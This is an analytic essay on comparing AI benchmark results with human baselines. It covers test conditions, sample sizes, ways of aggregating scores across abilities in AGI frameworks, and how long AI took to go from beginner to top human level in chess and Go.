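Small changes in how researchers run a test can change a model's rank as much as the choice of people it is compared with. Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice questions in two ways. It got 70.9 per cent right when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5 per cent when given some context, formatting instructions and a few worked examples. Among people who had passed the exam, those scores rank at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. The score OpenAI reported for this part was equivalent to the 69th percentile, so Martínez found that it understated what the model could do, even though OpenAI's overall rank was too high.

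Human scores are just as sensitive to how the test is given. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 153 people answer visual questions from ten AI benchmarks. In some trials people saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question. In others they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Average accuracy was 67 per cent in the first case and 81 per cent in the second, and on one benchmark the gap was 24 points. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the people who had only glimpsed the pictures, but only six beat the people who had taken their time.

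An 80-millisecond glimpse is an unreasonable standard for normal human performance, and Kang and colleagues recommend the relaxed version. But even the relaxed results differ from some published baselines. One of the ten benchmarks asks about small details in large pictures, and its published human accuracy is 99 per cent. In the new study people reached only 61 per cent at best, perhaps because they could not zoom in to see the details. The comparison is rough because the two studies used somewhat different sets of questions and answer options. Still, a model that scored 80 per cent would look much worse than people by the published baseline and much better by the new one.

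There is usually no way to check. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this kind. Fifty-two had no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested, and only one mentioned a time limit. These details are missing from the reports, but the original studies may have been careful.

Other kinds of benchmark have similar problems. In a 2025 position paper, Kevin Wei and co-authors argued that human baselines need more rigour and transparency. Romero and colleagues cite it as evidence that these baselines often rely on small or convenient samples, give people and models different questions, and leave out margins of error. Those margins can be very wide. Suppose a system outscores 15 of 20 people. Even if the 20 were chosen at random, the usual 95 per cent margin would run from about the 53rd to the 89th percentile of the wider population,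 so the system might be barely above average or close to the top tenth.

Developers could fix most of this problem by reporting the details of their human baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. It also asks for a reason if there is no human baseline.

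### One average person or ten people together

Even with a large sample and clear conditions, "human performance" can mean two very different numbers. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 online workers on a well-known set of 800 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a hidden rule has changed them, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Most participants got five puzzles, with three tries at each, and were paid $10.

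The average success rate was 76 per cent on the easier half of the puzzles and 64 per cent on the harder half. But about ten people tried each puzzle, and for 790 of the 800 (98.8 per cent), at least one of them found the answer.

LeGris and colleagues treat the averages as a measure of performance, meaning what a typical paid internet worker does at that rate of pay, and they expect different pay or time pressure to change them. They use the 98.8 per cent as evidence of competence, meaning what people can do in principle. That is a fair distinction, but the higher number is the score of a team. Suppose ten people each solve only 36 per cent of the puzzles, at random. The chance that at least one of them solves a given puzzle is

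1 − 0.64¹⁰ = 0.988,

which is 98.8 per cent again. The real participants were much better than that, although one in six of those who got the harder puzzles solved none of them. The point is that a group can cover nearly everything when no member comes close to doing so, and that its score goes up as the group grows.

A system that solved 80 per cent of the puzzles would therefore comfortably beat the average participant but fall far short of the 98.8 per cent that a critic might call "human level". That higher figure, which requires the machine to match the combined results of ten people, is the better comparison for whether AI can solve whatever people can solve, but the averages are the right one for whether AI is equivalent to a typical person. AI scores are ambiguous in the same way. One of the systems in the comparison, since passed by newer models, reached 42 per cent with two answers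 per puzzle, but it chose those answers after generating about 8,000 candidate programs.

### A benchmark's name and the ability

In 2024 *Nature* reported that AI nearly matched or exceeded people at tasks including reading comprehension and image classification. Mitchell replied in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, an essay named after the headline. Her main point was that a system can beat people on a benchmark without beating them at the ability the benchmark is named after, which is what its creators hoped to measure.

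Mitchell gave four reasons why a high score might mislead. The model may have seen the questions in training. It may have seen many similar ones and be relying on the resemblance. It may have found a shortcut. One program that identified skin cancers from photographs had learned to look for a ruler, because doctors had more often placed one next to malignant growths. And the score may not predict success outside the test as it does for people.

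Researchers can check for some of these. Ku's LSAT questions were newer than the models' training data, which rules out memorised answers. Shuffling the answer choices made no meaningful difference, which rules out one simple shortcut. For exams like that one, the last reason is now the most important. A bar exam works as a rough filter for people partly because someone who knows that much law can usually also follow a conversation with a client and remember it the next week. These abilities need to be tested separately in AI because they don't go together in the same way as they do in people.

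Martínez similarly complains that the bar exam itself covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and that practising lawyers don't spend their days on multiple-choice questions. When the legal AI company Harvey gave models whole legal tasks and required the result to satisfy every item on an expert's checklist, the scores were far lower. According to Harvey's *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results*, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1 per cent of the tasks. Newer models have since replaced it, and the marking was much stricter than an exam's. The 7.1 per cent isn't a rank among people either, since lawyers might also miss an item on many of the checklists. But a near-perfect exam score doesn't show that a model could do nearly all of a lawyer's work.

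Mitchell's warning applies to low scores too, because the answer key is sometimes wrong. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks, on subjects such as social situations, morality and humour. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7 per cent of the time. Agreement was highest for simple ethical questions, at 88 per cent. It was 45 per cent for judging whether a remark was supportive, when guessing would give 50. One such remark was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official answer was "unsupportive", but people rated the remark 69 out of 100 for supportiveness.

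This makes a comparison with "human level" hard to interpret. A model that has learned the habits of whoever wrote the key could score 95 per cent and appear to understand people better than people do. The benchmark could also understate a model's ability by marking it down for answering exactly as most people would. The disagreement doesn't mean that 30 per cent of the official answers are wrong, because the figure is an average over individuals, and a majority vote might agree with the key more often. The participants also rated each option on a sliding scale instead of picking one, and Ying and colleagues chose these subjects because people's judgements on them vary.

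### A scale for the whole world's population

Most of these problems come from comparing each system with whichever people happened to be available. Romero and colleagues propose a common reference group, everyone in the world, and a scale on which to place every test question. If p is the share of the world's population who would answer a question correctly, its level is

L = −log_B(p),

where B, the base, sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. With B = 10:

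- half of all people succeed: L = 0.3
- one in 10 succeeds: L = 1
- one in 100 succeeds: L = 2
- one in 1,000 succeeds: L = 3

An international test asked 15-year-olds to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19 per cent succeeded. If the same share of all people could do it, the level would be −log₁₀(0.19) = 0.72. But many adults have forgotten their school mathematics or never learned much. If only 5 per cent of all people would succeed (an invented figure), the level would be 1.3.

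A system that reliably answers questions at level 2 can do something that only one person in 100 can do. This scale shows differences at the top more clearly than percentiles do. Going from the 99th percentile to the 99.9th is a gain of less than one percentile point, but it is a whole level on this scale, the same as going from the 90th to the 99th.

The scale also lets us compare abilities. Romero and colleagues started from existing written descriptions that grade questions from 0 to 5 on 18 kinds of ability and knowledge. People who use these grades normally assume that each step up makes success about ten times rarer. Romero and colleagues checked this against data from school tests, reasoning tests and a large British health study, and found that the true factor varied widely between abilities. It was about 32 for volume (how much a person has to read and work through), 17 for attention,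 5 for knowledge, 1.6 for comprehension and 1.26 for spatial reasoning.

So two systems can improve by the same number of grades and overtake very different numbers of people. Suppose a system goes up two grades. The share of people who can match it shrinks by

- 32² ≈ 1,000 times for volume
- 5² = 25 times for knowledge
- 1.26² ≈ 1.6 times for spatial reasoning.

After correcting for this, Romero and colleagues found that current AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities. That fits with uneven progress, and separate scales for each ability could supply the human reference points for profiles like Google DeepMind's, which covers ten faculties. But the individual numbers are rough. The researchers left out every question that needed a picture, which seriously limits a test of spatial reasoning, and few of the remaining questions were very hard. For social cognition,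 the questions graded as harder came out easier, probably because there were too few examples.

A bigger weakness is how the researchers got p. Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of the world's population, so the researchers asked language models to estimate the result. Each model read the question, a description of the people who had taken the test, and their success rate, then adjusted that rate for differences in age, schooling, health and so on.

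To test this, the researchers gave the models results for one part of a sample, such as the younger participants, and asked them to predict the already known results for the whole sample. On a set of short reasoning questions, the models' predictions were off by 3 or 4 percentage points, about half the error from assuming that the whole group would do as well as the part. On an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren, they were off by 12 to 16 points. The adjustment brought no clear benefit there, because the unadjusted figures were off by about 13 points and gave a better ranking of the questions by difficulty.

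The method also worked much better for some countries than for others. For a group that included the United States, England and Australia, the predictions tracked the real results moderately well, with a correlation of 0.59 (1 is perfect and 0 is no relation). For another group, which included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was 0.02. The method therefore fails for many of the people the original tests left out, which is where a world scale needs it most. Romero and colleagues acknowledge the bias and expect better models and data to reduce it. Better models may help, but confirming that would require new tests of real people in those countries.

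Even a perfect world scale would not settle which people an AI should be compared with. As Romero and colleagues point out, the world's population includes babies and people with dementia, so it is easier to beat than a sample of healthy, educated adults. Rare abilities are also unevenly spread. A question that only one person in 1,000 can answer is at level 3, but about eight million people can answer it. If the question is about dentistry, many of them are dentists, and any competent dentist could answer it.

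## From many separate scores to one verdict

A claim that AI matches nearly everyone covers many abilities, so evaluating it requires combining the results of many tests. This is hard because a system can outrank 90 per cent of people on every test while most people still beat it on at least one. A system can also have a respectable average score and be completely unable to do one of the things tested.

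### Ten tests at the 90th percentile

Suppose a system is at the 90th percentile on each of ten abilities, so 10 per cent of people beat it on each one. The share of people who beat it on at least one ability depends on how much those ten groups overlap.

If the abilities are perfectly correlated, the same people come top in everything, and only 10 per cent ever beat the system. If the abilities are independent, a person's rank on one gives no clue to the others. Each person then has a 0.9 chance of losing to the system on each test, and the share who win at least once is

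1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65.

Human abilities lie between these extremes. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single common factor typically explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores. If every pair of ten abilities has a correlation of 0.5, the common factor explains (1 + 9 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 55 per cent, so 0.5 is a reasonable figure to use.

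The calculation assumes that scores follow bell curves, and that half of the variation in each score comes from a common factor and half from something specific to that ability. A person's level of the common factor is g, measured in standard deviations from the average. The 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above average, so a person loses to the system on a given test with probability Φ(1.81 − g), where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point and 1.81 is 1.28 ÷ √0.5. The chance of losing all ten tests is that probability to the tenth power. This chance averages 0.60 over the whole population, so 40 per cent of people beat the system on at least one test.

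The same calculation for a system at the 99th percentile gives much smaller shares:

| Correlation between abilities | Beaten at something by (90th percentile on all ten) | Beaten at something by (99th percentile on all ten) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% of people | 1% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 7% |
| 0 | 65% | 10% |

If the ten abilities were independent, the system would have to reach the 99.9th percentile in each one for only 1 per cent of people to beat it in at least one.

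Averaging the ten scores gives the opposite impression. Few people are good at everything, so a system at the 90th percentile on each ability has an average above the 90th percentile. If the correlation between abilities is 0.5, its average is at about the 96th. If the abilities are independent, the standard deviation of people's averages is smaller than that of their single scores by a factor of √10, so the system goes from 1.28 standard deviations above the mean on each ability to 4.05 on the average. Only about one person in 40,000 then has a better average, even though 65 per cent of people beat the system on at least one ability.

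### An average that includes a zero

The best-known attempt to put AI's general ability into one number is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. To measure this, the paper adapts a standard theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built from about a century of test results, into ten domains worth 10 points each. A total of 100 means AGI.

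| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Long-term memory storage means learning something new and keeping it. The sample questions ask for yesterday's conversation topic, a grocery list, or a balance sheet in the format that colleagues agreed on earlier in the week. GPT-5's overall score was more than twice GPT-4's, but both scored zero on long-term memory storage.

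Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scored 90 but had no memory storage would be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'", so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores with the total. Ninety is the highest total a system can get with a zero on one component. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest components, which is hard to reconcile with a score that adds the components up.

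GPT-5's score of 57 measures how close it comes to full marks, which would require mastering everything in the tests, something most graduates haven't done. The score isn't a percentile, so it doesn't show how many people GPT-5 outscores. Burnell and colleagues cite this framework among existing efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance.

A score of 57 also doesn't measure how much of the work is finished. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, a commentary by one of the framework's co-authors and a journalist, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) took the result to suggest that AI was "already halfway to AGI", and thought the rest would mostly take ordinary research and engineering. That may be right, but it needs its own evidence, because the missing points could take far more effort than those already scored, as Bar-Hillel warned about translation. The article's forecast uses a better threshold,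 a score of at least 95. Khoja gives a 50 per cent chance of reaching it by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. A system that scores 95 can't have a zero in any domain, since even with full marks everywhere else, it would need 5 points out of 10 in its weakest.

GPT-5 is now several generations old, but newer official scores are hard to find. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still used the 2025 figures. Some of the gaps have surely narrowed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest level of a research mathematics benchmark. The results are still uneven, though, and the model scored only 41.4 per cent on a test called AutomationBench.

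Astra's most interesting result is on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal for itself. The same model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard testing software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

### Whether notes count as memory

The zero for memory therefore depends partly on what the examiner counts as the system. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports that without a memory component, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, both much newer than GPT-5, failed every task that depended on earlier sessions. The test covered only 50 episodes in a single domain, and its design almost guaranteed this result, since no model, however intelligent, can recover facts that only an earlier conversation contained. It is harder to say whether a model that looks things up in its own stored notes has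 the missing ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of such workarounds, in which a strength compensates for a weakness, and call them "capability contortions". For example, because a model can hold a very long text in working memory, developers feed it the whole history of a project each time. The researchers argue that this is expensive and fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated context.

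Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and separating them may be impossible. The human brain has specialised parts too. The researchers admit that, awkwardly, a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

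To find out whether AI can match people, it seems right to test the whole system, provided the test lasts long enough. If stored notes let a system use on Friday what it learned on Monday, an employer will care little that the model itself didn't change. If the notes stop working after three weeks, a three-week test will reveal it. A single session wouldn't show that the notes work across days or that they later stop working.

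### How far strengths can make up for weaknesses

Any total involves a decision about compensability, the degree to which strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a formula that makes this decision adjustable. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p).

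The exponent p controls how heavily low scores count. Take a system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another:

- p = 1, the ordinary average: (90 + 10) ÷ 2 = 50
- p = 0, the geometric mean: √(90 × 10) = 30
- p = −1, the harmonic mean: 2 ÷ (1/90 + 1/10) = 18
- p falling without limit, the minimum: 10.

(At p = 0 the formula itself doesn't work, since it would divide by zero, but the results approach the geometric mean as p approaches 0.)

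Fourati applied this to the ten domain scores. GPT-5 scores 58 with the ordinary average, 16 with the geometric mean and 0 with the harmonic mean. The 58 is one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues now give. To avoid choosing one exponent, Fourati also averaged the results over every p from −1 to 1. On this area measure, GPT-5 scores 24 and GPT-4 scores 7.

The 16 needs a closer look. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero should reduce the result to zero. GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage. It gets 16 only because Fourati substitutes a tiny constant for any zero, to stop the formula from collapsing. Recalculating the geometric mean with other constants gives:

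| What replaces the zero | GPT-5's geometric mean |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| One hundred-millionth of full marks | 10 |
| One millionth | 16 |
| One hundredth | 39 |

Every tenfold increase in the constant multiplies the result by the tenth root of 10, or about 1.26. Fourati gives the constant as 0.000001 and the scores on a scale from 0 to 100, which would produce the result of 10. The published result of 16 comes from using the same constant with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

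Fourati suggests treating the constant as the least ability that a test could detect. But no test of this kind can detect a millionth of human ability, and 1 per cent seems at least as realistic. Setting the constant to 1 per cent also raises the area measure, from 24 to about 36. The figures of 16 and 24 therefore reflect an arbitrary technical choice as well as GPT-5's abilities, and nobody should quote them as percentages of the way to AGI. Fourati supports the 24 by noting that it is close to GPT-5's score of 10 to 18 per cent on a set of difficult visual puzzles, while the ordinary average is far higher. This is weak support, because the puzzle designers could have produced almost any percentage by making the puzzles easier or harder.

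Fourati's general point still holds: if other strengths can't fully replace memory, the ordinary average overstates what GPT-5 can do. His measure also shows how quickly a verdict could change. He imagines a successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30 instead of 0 for memory storage. Its ordinary average would rise by three points to 61, while its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55. Someone who tracked only the average would hardly notice that the system had begun to remember things, but relying only on the geometric mean might lead them to report no progress for years and then a sudden leap.

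The choice of abilities to test can affect the score more than the formula does. Fourati also applied his area measure to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, using 17 published benchmarks. The model scored 67, close to its ordinary average of 72, so it looks well balanced. But none of the 17 benchmarks tests whether it remembers anything from one day to the next. Fourati warns that such a score covers only the abilities tested.

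Compensability also matters within a single benchmark. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports results for 615 questions under a standard rule and a stricter one called "Complete Answer". Claude Fable 5 scores 88.0 per cent under the first and 50.9 per cent under the second. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash are about three points apart under the standard rule (84.9 and 81.6 per cent) but more than 14 apart under the stricter one (46.5 and 32.0 per cent). A buyer who needs complete answers would learn little from the standard score about how these two models differ.

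### Unequal weights

Another remedy is to keep the average but count some abilities more than others. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues against weighting the ten domains equally. With equal weights, having no speed lowers a system's score as much as having no memory. But a slow system can still learn over time, while one that retains nothing can't build on its experience, however fast and knowledgeable it is.

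Reynolds proposes weighting each ability partly by how closely it correlates with general intelligence in human test data, and partly by judgements about which abilities depend on which. His illustrative weights range from 14 per cent for reasoning to 6 per cent for speed. Memory storage gets only 7 per cent, down from 10. Applying these weights to Hendrycks and colleagues' scores raises GPT-5 from 57 to 64. A system that was perfect except for having no memory storage would score 93 instead of 90.

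A likely reason for the low weight is that human test data measure how people differ. Almost everybody can remember yesterday, so this ability explains little about why one person does better than another, however essential it is. An AI can lack an ability that nearly all people have, and weights based on human differences will tend to understate that loss. Reynolds offers his weights only as a starting point and wants developers to publish the equal-weight score alongside the weighted one. He would revise the weights once researchers can get better evidence by weakening one ability in an AI at a time and measuring how much its other abilities decline.

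Reynolds's other proposal deals with memory more directly. Examiners would teach a system something, close the session, wait, and test it again without outside help. A model whose reasoning score falls from 70 per cent to 30 per cent after a day has relied on something temporary. This drop is unlikely for skills that come from training, because an unaltered model starts each session with the same abilities. The delay matters most for what the system learned in the first session, which is also where Hendrycks and colleagues found the zero.

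### Above average for a ten-year-old

A test from 2026 shows how a high overall score can conceal a very low part in newer models. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, built ten web-based tasks modelled on a standard intelligence test for children. They converted the results into scores on which the average child of a given age gets 100 and the standard deviation is 15. These are the scores of an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, using the norms for ten-year-olds:

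| | Score | Position among ten-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 120 | 91st percentile |
| Verbal | 174 | Beyond any usable ranking |
| Working memory | 180 | Beyond any usable ranking |
| Visual and abstract reasoning | 56 | About 2 in 1,000 score lower |
| Processing speed | 65 | About 1 in 100 score lower |

The overall score is that of a bright child, but the verbal and visual scores are almost eight standard deviations apart. If the two abilities have a correlation of 0.5, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 1 across the population, so a gap this large would essentially never occur in a child. A psychologist who sees an overall score of 120 for a child can reasonably expect at least passable results on every part, but the same inference fails for GPT-5.4.

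The highest scores aren't meaningful as ranks either. Taken literally, a score of 180 would put the agent ahead of all but about one child in 20 million, and no test developer has examined that many children. The agent got everything right on tasks such as repeating a string of digits, which is easy for a computer, and those points offset its failures with blocks and patterns.

The test has important limitations. Shen and colleagues wrote new tasks instead of using the original clinical ones, so the original norms may not fit them exactly. The agent had to click and type in a web browser, which probably lowered its speed score. Its instructions also assigned it an age, because the study mainly aimed to test whether agents can imitate children. The assigned age barely affected the marks. GPT-5.4 earned 53 per cent of them as a seven-year-old and 52 per cent as a sixteen-year-old, but its overall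 score fell from 131 to 103 because the norms are higher for older children.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a different weak point, processing speed. With the ten-year-old norms, it scored 56 on that measure, as low as GPT-5.4's worst result. It scored 128 overall, and its 89 for visual and abstract reasoning was below average but well within the normal range.

Older models resembled GPT-5.4 on tasks from the adult version of the test. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, found that leading models from around 2024 generally ranked at or above the 98th percentile for verbal comprehension and working memory. For visual reasoning, all were below the 1st percentile except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was at the 10th.

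### Google DeepMind's profile

The profile that Burnell and colleagues propose avoids the choice of formula because it keeps a separate percentile for each of the ten faculties. Their condition for saying that a system matches almost anyone is the 99th percentile on all ten. Like Fourati's minimum, this condition depends on the weakest faculty, so strength elsewhere cannot make up for a low score.

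In the earlier calculation, with a correlation of 0.5 between faculties, a system at exactly the 99th percentile on all ten would lose to about 7 per cent of people on at least one, so "almost anyone" is a fair description. But the condition is demanding, since only about one person in 100,000 would meet it. Burnell and colleagues considered an even stricter one, matching the best person in the sample on every faculty, but a maximum is hard to estimate reliably because it depends on a single person.

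Their lower threshold is also stricter than it sounds. They describe a system below the human median on one or more faculties as having significant weaknesses, but by this standard most people have them too. If the correlation between faculties is 0.5, the chance that a person is above the median on all ten is exactly 1 in 11. (Each score, measured from the median, is the sum of a common part and an equally variable specific part. A person is above the median on everything only if the common part is greater than the negative of each specific part, which makes it the largest of eleven equally variable quantities.) GPT-5.4 differs from most people in the depth of its weakness, so a profile should show how far a system is below the median as well as which side it is on.

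Keeping ten scores separate does not remove the problem of averaging either, because each faculty contains several abilities. Burnell and colleagues leave open how to combine tasks within a faculty, though they mention simple aggregation as one option and prefer statistical models that account for the difficulty of each item. Hendrycks and colleagues' results show that a simple sum can hide a zero in one ability. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for reasoning included a zero for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback. Its 4 out of 10 for memory retrieval came entirely from fluency, and it scored zero for avoiding made-up answers.

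Splitting the faculties further eventually makes any standard impossible to meet, because a critic who keeps dividing abilities will always find a low one, in a machine or in a person. For example, a system at the 99th percentile on each of 100 independent abilities would lose to 63 per cent of people on at least one of them. Dividing should probably stop when a further split no longer affects any task that people care about, and Burnell and colleagues do want tests of real work alongside the profile.

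Nobody can fill in the whole profile yet. When Burnell and colleagues published the proposal in March 2026, they found large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). The abilities that lack adequate tests include learning from experience, which Hendrycks and colleagues identified as perhaps the main bottleneck.

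### Do AI abilities rise together?

A single number would be easier to defend if AI systems that were better at one thing were reliably better at everything else. Psychologists use this pattern in people to justify an overall intelligence score, and Krakauer looked for it in AI, treating language models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, coding and graduate science, one common factor explained 90 per cent of the variation, compared with the 40 to 60 per cent typical of humans. An earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, which he cites, found about 66 per cent across 591 models.

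This is evidence for the inference. Someone who knows that a model is ahead on four of these benchmarks can predict fairly well that it will be ahead on the fifth, and perhaps on a similar test nobody has run yet. But the pattern is partly due to models improving over time. Krakauer notes that early models are bad at everything and late models good at everything, which produces high correlations even if separate improvements caused the gains. Developers also train on overlapping collections of text and aim at the same well-known benchmarks.

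The pattern may have weakened. On four of the benchmarks, the common factor explained 92 per cent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained 64 per cent among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer interprets this as growing specialisation, with some models better at long searches for a solution and others at recalling facts. He acknowledges that four models are too few to establish this. With only four, a single factor would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. The benchmarks had also become too easy, and when nearly every model gets close to full marks, the small differences between them may be mostly noise.

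Even a perfect common factor would not show that AI's weak abilities are close to human level. Suppose three successive models rank at the 60th, 80th and 95th percentiles of people in mathematics, and at the 1st, 2nd and 3rd in reading diagrams. The models improve in the same order on both, yet all three read diagrams worse than almost everyone. And an ability that every model lacks completely can't appear in the analysis at all, because if they all score zero for memory storage, for example, there is no variation to explain.

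Galatzer-Levy and colleagues come closer to testing whether progress carries over. They wrote new tests that go well beyond the range of human tests and gave them to six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. After adjusting for question difficulty, they found that the newest model's odds of answering correctly were more than 50 times the oldest's, enough to raise a 10 per cent chance of being right to about 85 per cent.

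Two tests posed the same kind of algebra problem, one in words and the other in pictures. Given several balanced scales, the models had to work out which shapes would balance another. They soon came close to mastering the version in words but improved much more slowly on the version in pictures. Progress was slower still on a third test, which asked what was missing from a picture. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect a basic limitation in how the models work, but they also mention a simpler possibility, that the models were trained on too little suitable visual material. If that is the cause, better training data could raise the visual scores quickly.

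## From typical people to the best people

Even when a test measures a single ability well, an AI system that matches typical people on it may be far behind the best people. Chess programs took about half a century to go from beginner level to the top, but image-recognition programs went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years. Whether AI will "soon" match nearly everyone depends partly on which example is the better guide, a question people were arguing about well before today's language models existed.

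### The village idiot and Einstein

*My Childhood Role Model* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, gives the best-known argument that AI would go quickly from matching typical people to matching the best. Yudkowsky wrote that people think of intelligence as running from the village idiot to Einstein because they deal only with other people in everyday life. On a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, the two men are almost side by side. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein may have had only a few "engine tweaks", while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from either man's.

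Yudkowsky's essay is mostly about how far intelligence could go beyond Einstein's. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander explained what the argument would mean for the speed of AI progress. Suppose AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030. If the stages are evenly spaced, it will match an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. If Yudkowsky is right, it could match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

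The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's scale at a conference in 2006 and told him that Einstein should be "way off on the right". They may have been thinking of different things. Yudkowsky was comparing brain designs, and two brains of nearly the same design can perform very differently.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research project AI Impacts, took the other side. The project's *The range of human intelligence* argues that human performance varies widely even though human brains are very similar. A 1957 study found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. Runners have similar bodies, yet the fastest run a mile in about a quarter of the time a mediocre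 runner takes.

Some of this is weaker than it looks. People who set competitions choose problems that will separate the entrants, so a wide spread of marks is partly their doing. And a tenfold difference in output doesn't require a tenfold difference in ability. Suppose a scientist's output depends on eight skills, from choosing a problem to writing up the result, and their effects multiply. Someone who is only a third better at each will produce

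(4/3)⁸ ≈ 10 times as much.

AI Impacts also explains why people would differ a good deal even if brains are very hard to improve. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection takes time to remove them. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would make it better. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain may have almost the same structure as a healthy one, and nobody would conclude it is easy to get from one to the other.

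This is a good answer to the argument from similar brains, but it works just as well against anyone who infers slow AI progress from the wide range of human performance. AI Impacts accepts that human variation alone reveals little about the pace of AI progress. The better evidence is how long AI has taken to get from the level of typical people to that of the best.

### How long the crossings took

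In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), Grace pointed out that chess programs had spent about four decades beating better and better players. AI Impacts later estimated the times for several tasks more carefully, including how long programs took to reach beginner level in the first place:

| Task | First attempt to beginner (years) | Beginner to the top (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | about 49 |
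| English draughts | about 4 | about 38 |
| Go | up to 19 | more than 30 |
| Naming what is in a picture | more than 14 | 3 |

The chess figure comes from Elo ratings, which measure strength by results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should take about ten of every eleven points in their games. A beginner has a rating of about 800, an average player 1500, and the highest human rating ever is 2882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures from 1957, when a program was at about 800, to 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902. It uses 2006 rather than 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion, because winning one match doesn't prove that a program is the stronger player overall. The starting point is uncertain, since the rating of 800 comes from a diagram in a 1999 book that gives no source for it.

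From those two points, programs improved by an average of

(2902 − 800) ÷ 49 ≈ 43 points a year.

By 2020 the best program was rated 3558, a further gain of about 47 points a year. Programs did not slow down at the human record, where critics often expect progress to be slowest, but passed it at roughly the average speed of the previous half-century. They took a long time to cross the human range because it is wide. At 43 points a year, getting from the average player to the best takes 32 years.

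The dates for Go are less certain. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relied on informed guesses for the early years because programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no ratings. By those guesses, programs were above beginner level by 1987. The end date is 2017, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player. Yet the last stretch, from professional level to the top, took months instead of decades. Alexander recalls that in September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game, and by March 2016 AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players, by four games to one.

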